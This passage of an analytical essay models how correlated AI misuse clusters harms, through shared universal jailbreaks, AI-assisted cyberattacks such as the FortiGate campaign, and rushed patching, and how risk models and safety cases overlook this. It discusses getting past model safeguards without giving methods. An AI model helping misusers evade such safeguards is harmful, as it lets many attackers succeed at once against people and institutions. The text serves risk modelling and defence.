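A large stock of known but unfixed flaws is also worth stealing. EternalBlue was a single exploit. A leaked list of several hundred serious flaws could supply many more attackers, although each attacker would still have to turn a flaw into a working attack.

### What diverse models add and what they cost

Using several models should reduce shared misses, but the benefit depends heavily on how much their errors differ. Suppose a company's main filter misses 1% of attacks, and the company adds a second filter from another supplier that misses 3%. An attack then succeeds only if both filters miss it.

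| Correlation between the filters' misses | Attacks that get past both | Successes per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 9 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the two filters together give the company almost no more protection than the better one alone. They also cause more false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate emails and either one can block a message, the company could lose up to 4% of its legitimate emails. Before paying for a second filter, the company should test both on the same attacks and count how many get past both, because different brand names are weak evidence that the filters make different errors.

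Companies could also use different models, which would make them less likely to fail on the same day. But a bank that chose a weaker model to add variety would suffer more fraud itself, while most of the benefit would go to others.

Defences that don't rely on a model to detect attacks probably add more variety than a second model does. A passkey, which replaces a password with a code stored on the user's device, works only on the genuine website, so a scam email meant to steal a password fails however well a model wrote it. Anthropic also recommends multi-factor authentication and safer default settings because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. These measures have flaws too, but probably not the same ones as a language model.

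A security team can guard against outages and refusals by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines, as the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests. The provider can't withdraw it or change its filters. The team would have to pay for hardware that it may rarely use, and accept a model some months behind the best. It would also need to practise with the model to learn its limits before an attack.

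## When many attacks at once do more damage than the same attacks spread out

Most of the calculations so far have treated every success as equally harmful, whether it happened alone or in the same month as ninety others. Correlation changes the average damage only if damage isn't proportional to the number of successes, so in those calculations it left the average unchanged.

### Three ways damage can grow

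Suppose one country has 10 successful attacks every year, while another has 20 in one year and none in the next. Both average 10 a year. Their average losses depend on how damage grows with the number of attacks:

- Proportional. Each attack costs $1 million, whatever else is happening. Both countries lose $10 million a year on average.
- Faster than proportional. Responders can deal with 10 attacks a year, and any further attack costs $3 million instead of $1 million. The first country still loses $10 million a year. The second loses $40 million in its bad years and nothing in the others, for an average of $20 million.
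- Saturating. The first attack in a year does $10 million of damage and later ones add nothing, perhaps because they would destroy the same thing. The first country loses $10 million a year and the second averages $5 million.

This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If each additional attack adds more damage than the one before, more variation around the same average number of attacks raises the average damage, and if each adds less, more variation lowers it.

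### Responders who can handle 30 cases a year

In the earlier example, a thousand misusers averaged 10 successes a year. Suppose responders can handle up to 30 a year. If the misusers are independent, the total almost never exceeds 30, so the expected number of unhandled cases is practically zero. With the shared tool that works well in one year in ten, a bad year has 91 successes, and 61 of them go unhandled. In other years, none do, so the average is 0.1 × 61, or about 6 a year. About six in ten victims therefore get no help, even though responders could handle three times the average number of cases.

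| 1,000 misusers | Average successes | Average unhandled cases | Years with at least 1 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | practically 0 | over 99.99% |
| Shared tool, one year in ten | 10 | 6.1 | 67% |
| Shared tool, one year in a hundred | 10 | 2.5 | 99.9% |
| Complete correlation | 10 | 9.7 | 1% |

Each of the three columns of figures shows one kind of damage. Correlation leaves the first unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

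The effect on unhandled cases depends on how many cases responders can handle. If every misuser's chance of success alternates between 0.5% and 1.5%, bad years average 15 successes, which responders can still handle. If they could handle only 5 cases a year, about 5 would go unhandled with independent misusers and 8.6 with the shared tool, a smaller gap than before. Clustering does the most extra damage when responders can easily handle the cases in an ordinary year but have far too little capacity for a bad one.

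Unhandled cases might wait in a queue. Suppose the responders work on one case at a time and each takes 12 days, so they can handle about 30 a year. With independent misusers, a third of victims would find the responders busy, and the average victim would wait about three days. In a bad year with the shared tool, the queue would grow to about 61 cases by December, and the average victim would wait about a year. A fraud investigation might still succeed after that delay, but a hospital couldn't wait that long to recover encrypted records.

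### Fraud

Of the three domains, fraud comes closest to doing damage in proportion to the number of attacks. A thousand thefts of $5,000 from strangers cost $5 million whether they happen in one week or over a year, at least while banks can keep up.

Banks can sometimes recall a stolen payment if they act before the thief moves the money on. Suppose a bank's staff can recover 50 payments a day. On a day with 40 thefts they might recover everything, but on a day with 200 the thieves keep the proceeds of 150. Large losses could also use up the reserves of a small bank or its insurer. But a sudden wave is easy to notice, and a bank that responds by delaying all unusual transfers might lose less than if the same thefts were spread over a year.

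Banks publish little about how large a surge their fraud teams could absorb, so it is hard to say when damage would start to grow faster than the number of attacks. The police probably already have more cases than they can handle. In many countries they investigate only a small share of reported frauds, so it matters less whether extra cases arrive together, because almost all of them would go uninvestigated either way.

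### Cyberattacks and the shortage of responders

The evidence of limited capacity is much better for cyberattacks. On 29 October 2026, the Israeli company Sygnia, which helps organisations recover from hacking, turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms, most of which reported large increases in breaches that month. Many put the rise at 30% to 100%, compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026.

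The responders in the example could handle triple their average caseload. Real responders evidently have less spare capacity, since a rise of that size led some to start refusing work. They were already stretched before AI could do much hacking. Mint's *Rise in cyberattacks stretches and stresses defenders* reports a 2022 IBM survey in which 68% of 1,100 responders said it was common to be assigned two or more incidents at once.

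The shortage doesn't affect all victims equally. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident response company, told NBC News that firms were giving priority to customers with existing contracts and turning down most other organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. Large banks probably have such contracts more often than schools do.

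The October figures need to be read with caution. Rapid7's caseload rose 41% from a year earlier, but its number of severe incidents stayed level, and it described a year-long climb. Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than in October 2025, though Sophos billed 23% more hours. These companies also sell the service they describe as scarce. Carmakal says a team of a few people can now attack hundreds of organisations, so a surge in victims doesn't show that many separate misusers succeeded at once, though responders have the same workload whether 91 cases come from 91 misusers or one.

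Attackers can run out of capacity too. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and would return later, according to Sygnia's chief executive. Such limits might stop criminals from fully exploiting a surge, but they don't help a victim whose systems are already locked.

Overloading responders can also lead to more attacks. In the self-exciting model, if slow repairs raised n (the average number of further attacks that each attack directly causes) from 0.5 to 0.8, each original attack would lead to an average of 5 attacks, including itself, instead of 2. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) models how responders can limit attacks, with a second phase in which they reduce the rate of new attacks and make each one less contagious.

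They also show how a planner could overestimate n. In a simulation where the true value of n was 0.71, the publication of software flaws also triggered new attacks. A model that ignored the flaws put n at 1.04, which would mean attacks multiplying without limit, while a model that included them put it at 0.69. A team with few staff needs to know whether earlier attacks or published flaws are causing the new ones, because isolating infected computers does little to stop attackers who are reacting independently to the same flaw.

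Damage can also grow faster than the number of attacks when services back each other up. If ransomware closes one of a city's two hospitals, ambulances can go to the other, but if both close on the same day, some patients may have nowhere to go. Shared suppliers make simultaneous closures more likely. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) contrasts ordinary years, when losses are isolated enough for an insurer to pool them, with a cloud failure that hits a large share of the insurer's customers at once. It adds that some firms can postpone their work with little loss while others suffer severe damage immediately, so total losses can differ greatly even when the same number of firms are interrupted.

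### Biological attacks

The damage from biological attacks may level off as their number grows, because a single epidemic can cause most of it. If a pathogen has already spread around the world, releasing it again a month later adds little. For a given average number of releases, clustering would then reduce the expected damage.

Saturation is unlikely to be complete, though. A second pathogen might need its own tests and vaccine, and its patients would arrive at hospitals that the first had already filled. Suppose a region has 1,000 hospital beds, and a disease kills 10% of patients who get a bed and 40% of those who don't. If 1,000 people need beds at once, 100 die. If 2,000 do, 500 die, so twice as many patients means five times as many deaths.

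*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites a study which found that Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. The study covers one natural epidemic, so it can't show what two deliberate ones would do. But it suggests that damage from small outbreaks could grow faster than the number of patients, until an epidemic is so large that another adds little. Two outbreaks of 1,000 patients each would be worse in the same month than a year apart, although the timing would matter much less if either could infect most of the world.

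If successful attacks are very rare, whether they happen together or spread out matters little unless a shared cause, such as a failed safeguard, lets several groups succeed at once.

### The November 2026 outages

In the week to 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency all had outages. The FAA's outage caused the longest nationwide halt to departing flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

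One of the outages has a reported connection to AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the NSA's classified network failed because of patching for the PHP flaws that AI had helped find. He said some systems had not come back up as expected. Unnamed sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

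Other failures seem to have had different causes. The FAA's administrator told Congress that a technician had installed a router badly in Arkansas, which flooded a backup line with traffic, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, well before the PHP disclosure, and didn't say what the fix was for. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), two unnamed people told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching, but the FAA's account doesn't fit that explanation.

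The timing of the outages alone proves little, because some run of outages has to be the worst in any 13 years, even if outages are independent. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) cites an analysis by Rohit Krishnan, who found that this run was probably the worst in 13 years. Analysts interviewed in WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* found that explanation plausible, though some thought there was too little information to confirm it. An independent inquiry may not come soon. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the federal board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves.

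Even if patching caused only the NSA's outage, the episode suggests that defensive changes can do damage themselves. Defenders who learn of a flaw on the same day tend to change their systems at about the same time, and some of those changes go wrong. They are also making many more changes. Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

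Suppose organisations must patch 10,000 systems, each patch has a 1% chance of breaking its system, and engineers can repair 10 systems a day. If the patching takes 100 days, about one system breaks each day and the engineers repair it the same day, so the systems lose 100 days of service in total. If they all patch on the first day, 100 systems break at once. The last ones repaired wait ten days, and the total rises to 550 days.

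Patching over 100 days would leave many systems open to attack for months, which could easily do more harm than it prevented. But spreading the work over ten days would keep breakages to about 10 a day, which the engineers could repair as they arose. That might be worth the extra exposure if attackers can't yet exploit the flaw reliably, but if they are already using it, patching at once and accepting the breakages could still be better.

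The *Observer* article adds that the staff who install patches also have to finish older projects and deliver new AI ones. A burst of security work therefore takes time from other maintenance and may cause failures in systems that had no security flaw.

### Bales's polycrisis model

Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, extends this reasoning from many harms of one kind to harms of different kinds. In his polycrisis model, AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. He uses that term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

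The harms Bales considers include misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also accidents, unemployment and growing inequality. They interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond, and he describes four ways this could happen. Inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state, wealthy people could protect themselves and lose interest in solving the problem, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on a response. The fourth, exhaustion of capacity, is the most relevant to misuse. Dealing with one harm uses up money, staff and attention that another harm also requires.

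Interaction and correlation are separate ideas, and a small calculation shows how they combine. Let F be the number of frauds in a year and H the number of hacks, and suppose that

damage = F + H + 0.1 × F × H,

where the last term represents the extra damage from having to deal with both. If F and H each average 10 and are independent of each other, the average damage is 10 + 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 30. Interaction has raised it from 20 to 30 without any correlation.

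Suppose that fraudsters and hackers both rely on the tool from the earlier example, so their bad years coincide. The average of F × H is then 0.1 × 91 × 91 + 0.9 × 1 × 1, or about 829, and average damage rises to about 103. If they relied on two tools whose bad years came at unrelated times, average damage would go back to 30, even though each crime would be as clustered as before. With this kind of interaction, average damage depends on whether different harms have their bad years together.

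The 0.1 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Bales supports the claim about exhaustion mainly with Covid, which consumed British medical, scientific and government resources, and with research on disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters wear down a community's resilience. This is reasonable evidence that institutions can become overloaded, but weaker evidence that AI-assisted fraud would hamper the response to a cyberattack, or a cyberattack the response to an epidemic, because different staff often handle each. The closest recent evidence is the shortage of incident responders, but that shortage arose within a single domain.

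Bales also deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. He sets aside the possibility that AI will strengthen cyber defence more than attack, and notes that harms can offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other damage. He aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, and he calls the routes from a polycrisis to existential catastrophe speculative. Overloaded institutions are a much less speculative danger, and could do serious damage even without such a catastrophe.

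## What incident records and risk models can show

Records of past misuse could in principle show how strongly misusers' successes cluster. The simplest test is to count the successes in each year or month and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is about 1 when successes are rare and independent. It is 9.9 / 10, or 0.99, for the thousand independent misusers in the earlier example, and 738 / 10, or about 74, for the shared tool that works well in one year in ten.

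Short records give noisy ratios. Ten years of counts from independent misusers produce a ratio between about 0.3 and 2.1 in 95% of cases, so an analyst who gets 1.8 learns little about whether the harms are independent. A ratio near 74 would be easy to distinguish from that range, but a ten-year record can only produce one if the tool worked in at least one of those years.

### Why a quiet record proves little

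The chance that ten years pass without the tool working is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In such a decade, misusers average one success a year and the ratio is about 1, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the misusers are independent and would put the average harm at a tenth of its true value. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad year, the analyst would need 29 years of records, or 299 years if the tool works one year in a hundred.

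If a shared cause appeared in half of all years, the chance of ten years without one would be only 0.1%, so a quiet decade nearly rules out a frequency that high. A planner who thought "one year in ten" and "one year in a hundred" equally likely should lower the probability of the first from 50% to 28% after such a decade, provided that the frequency stays the same.

Counting by month gives more data points, but it doesn't help with a cause that lasts a year or more, because if no such cause arises in a decade, none of the 120 months will show its effect. Monthly counts are more useful for short-lived causes, such as jailbreaks that last two weeks.

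Even a very long record leaves some questions open. The long-run ratio is about 3.5 in two earlier examples, but one has frequent, mild bad years and the other has rare, severe ones that require far more capacity. Imitation can also raise the ratio to 3 or 4, even when misusers share no tool.

### How counting errors change the ratio

Undetected misuse makes misusers look more independent than they are. For rare successes, the ratio is roughly

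1 + (average count) × (variance of p) / (average p)².

The last fraction is about 7.3 for the shared tool. If investigators find every success, the average count is 10 and the ratio is 74. If they find one success in ten, the ratio drops to about 8, and if they find one in a hundred, it is 1.7, which is hard to tell from 1. The misusers are equally dependent in all three cases, so ratios from a large record and a small one aren't directly comparable.

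Most other errors raise the ratio. Suppose a company finds ten unrelated cases of misuse every month and publishes them in two reports a year, with 60 cases in each. Counting by publication date gives ten empty months and two with 60 cases, for a ratio of 50. Delays can be long even when cases aren't published in batches. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and its report.

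Growth in AI use can also look like correlation. If misusers are independent but their expected successes rise in equal steps from 2 to 38 a year over a decade, the variance-to-mean ratio of the yearly counts is about 7.6. Dividing the counts by a measure of use can correct for this. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles driven in California, which companies must report. For deepfakes, they had only the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, which is at best a rough guide to how many people make deepfakes.

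Publicity also makes independent incidents look clustered when reports are counted instead of incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news coverage, groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. Almost 30% of the incidents had only one report, while a few had very many. If every independent incident produced exactly five reports, the variance-to-mean ratio of the report counts would be 5. Uneven coverage makes it higher.

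### Six hundred firewalls and perhaps one attacker

The count also depends on how a single misuser is defined. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving a network. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, thinks the attacker was probably one person or a small group with limited skills, who wanted money and used AI to write tools and plan attacks. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords, without needing a flaw in the firewalls.

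Suppose a year's record contains ten unrelated successes every month, plus this campaign in one month. Counting the campaign as one success hardly changes the year's ratio, but counting it as 600 raises the ratio to about 460. The figure of 600 also overstates the number of victims, because some of the firewalls belonged to the same organisation. For this test, the campaign should count as one success.

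The attacker also used models from at least two AI companies. If each company banned an account and reported it, a database could list this one attacker as two misusers who succeeded in the same weeks.

AWS could piece the campaign together because the attacker left attack plans, victims' data and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker's campaign might have shown up as hundreds of separate break-ins, or not at all.

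### What the existing records allow

Public databases are large enough for some statistics. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. But both cover AI harms of all kinds, including accidents, and sometimes combine closely related events into one entry. Combining them avoids counting one campaign many times, but it can hide real clusters of separate misusers.

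AI companies have better information about individual users. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. These data don't provide the counts the test needs, because two half-years are too few periods, a banned account isn't a successful attack, and one person can hold several accounts. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the sample may not represent all misusers.

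Nobody seems to have published an estimate of clustering for successful AI misuse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". The nearest figure for AI comes from Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars. The variance-to-mean ratio of monthly incident counts, which would be about 1 if incidents were independent, was about 1.2 by date of incident and higher by date of report. The figure of 1.2 fits nearly independent accidents. So does the share of months without an incident, which was 57%, compared with the 56% or so expected if 75 incidents fell independently over 128 months. But the ratio is close to 1 partly because there were so few incidents. With ten times as many and the same relative swings in the underlying rate, it would be about 3.

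Ordinary hacking shows more clustering. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined half-yearly counts of hacks that exposed at least 10,000 people's records between 2005 and 2017. The ratio of variance to mean rose from 2 to 3.5. The fitted model lets the mean, μ, grow and sets the variance at μ + μ²/θ, where θ is a constant. The ratio is therefore 1 + μ/θ, which increases with the average number of hacks even if hackers are no more dependent on one another than before.

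These figures are a poor substitute for data on AI misuse. They mostly predate useful AI, and they count breaches rather than attackers, so one gang might account for several. Some of the clustering may also come from inconsistent reporting. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) found variances much larger than the mean for four types of data breach, including those caused by insiders. Dishonest employees at different firms have little reason to act in the same month, but the reports came from many sources that followed no consistent procedure.

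### Judging likelihood without counts

With so little data, analysts have to rely on models of how misuse happens. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose asking whether an AI system can be used for a given harmful purpose (plausibility), how well it works for that purpose compared with other tools (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use).

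The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't simulate misusers, and it has no term for a shared jailbreak. The number of misusers matters mainly at the last stage. Goldstein and Sastry point out that one terrorist caught asking a model about chemical weapons once is a very different risk from dozens of groups asking routinely. But those groups might all be asking because a jailbreak started working last week, or they might have unrelated reasons. A shared jailbreak could make the number of groups rise or fall suddenly, while with unrelated reasons it would probably change slowly. An analyst could distinguish these cases by adding a question about what the groups have in common.

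A shared jailbreak also makes the first stage more important. A tester who gets a system to do something harmful once has normally shown only that it can be done, but many misusers may be able to copy the method.

### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do put numbers on the risk. Working mainly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, they built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each calculates

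expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular hacking problems. They had nine human experts estimate the change for one kind of attack and used language models to simulate experts for the rest. AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine risk models, though Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

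These risk models multiply by the number of attackers rather than sampling each misuser separately. They also leave out a shared jailbreak, because Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker already has full access to the AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that even leading AI models can still be jailbroken, and suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

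That multiplier would give the right average loss but could hide the risk of a much larger loss in a single year. Suppose 1,000 attackers with full access each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If each attacker has only a 10% chance of getting access, the expected loss falls to $2 million. When attackers get access independently, the yearly loss is usually within about $1 million of that average. But if a single jailbreak gives all of them access in one year out of ten, the loss is about $20 million in that year and zero in the others.

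The models' published ranges don't cover this variation. Murray and colleagues explain that the ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so a wide range means the experts were unsure or disagreed. They add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed some amount, which is the figure a shared jailbreak changes most.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), including researchers from SaferAI, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and report that most current models "simply assume parameter independence", which they say is rarely justified. The parameters are quantities such as an AI's skill at writing malware and its skill at avoiding detection, but the problem is similar for misusers. They explain that modellers assume independence because the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from 10 for five parameters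 to 45 for ten, and estimating them all could add more uncertainty than it removes.

### A safety case with independent attempts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. Hired testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many novices would give up or fail because of the extra time. Finally, it multiplies the expected number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage per success.

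Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are spread evenly over the year and independent of one another, though they acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. Assuming independence doesn't affect the expected harm, which is the quantity they limit, because correlation doesn't change an average. The assumption would matter if the developer had promised that several attacks were unlikely to succeed in the same year.

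Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak separately. On a date the analyst chooses, the safeguards stop working for everyone, and all the attempts under way speed up. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make progress, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. The jailbreak is a shared cause, but because the analyst sets its date, the main estimate doesn't include its probability, or the chance that the developer overlooks it or responds too late. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, though a well-publicised one might attract more.

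An invented example shows what adding that probability would do. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success while the safeguards work. Suppose also that in 4% of years, a universal jailbreak goes unrepaired and raises each attempt's chance of success to 5%.

| 100 attempts a year | Average successes | At least 1 success | 3 or more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards always work | 0.1 | 10% | practically 0 |
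| Jailbreak averaged into each attempt, attempts independent | 0.3 | 26% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak shared by all attempts | 0.3 | 13% | 3.5% |

Leaving the jailbreak out makes the estimated average number of successes about a third of what it should be. Averaging the jailbreak's effect into each attempt's chance of success corrects the average, but it doubles the estimated chance of at least one success and makes three or more successes look a tenth as likely as they are.

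### Drawing the shared cause first

The last row of the table comes from a simulation that needs only one more step than the usual kind:

1. Draw the state of the shared cause for the year, such as whether a universal jailbreak goes unrepaired.
2. Set each misuser's chance of success for that state, leaving it unchanged for those who can't use the jailbreak.
3. Draw each misuser's result independently, using that chance.
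4. Repeat this many thousands of times, and report how often there is at least one success and how often successes exceed what institutions can handle, as well as the average.

Simulating a shared cause avoids most of the burden that worries Jackson and colleagues. A thousand misusers have 499,500 pairwise correlations, but the simulation needs only the probability of the shared cause, the chance of success when it is present, and the share of misusers it reaches. A shared cause would be easy to add to Murray and colleagues' models, which already start from the AI's score on a test and make the other factors depend on it.

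Other modellers already do something similar. Boumezoued and colleagues cite an insurance model that treats claims as independent except for a component representing shared software vulnerabilities. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI, supposes that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite exploits, and estimates the resulting damage. When experts and forecasters were told to assume that this ability was widely available, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. An overall forecast would also require the probability that AI provides this ability.

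Such probabilities are the weakest part of the correction. In the example with 100 attempts, the chance of three or more successes is about 0.9% if a jailbreak goes unfixed in 1% of years, and about 9% if one goes unfixed in 10% of years. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so modellers should publish results for several values.

AI companies could narrow the range without waiting for attacks to succeed. A developer knows when it learned of and blocked each universal jailbreak, and could use a year of those dates to estimate how often misusers could have had access at the same time. The estimate would be too low, because it would leave out the time before the developer learned of each jailbreak and any jailbreaks it never found.
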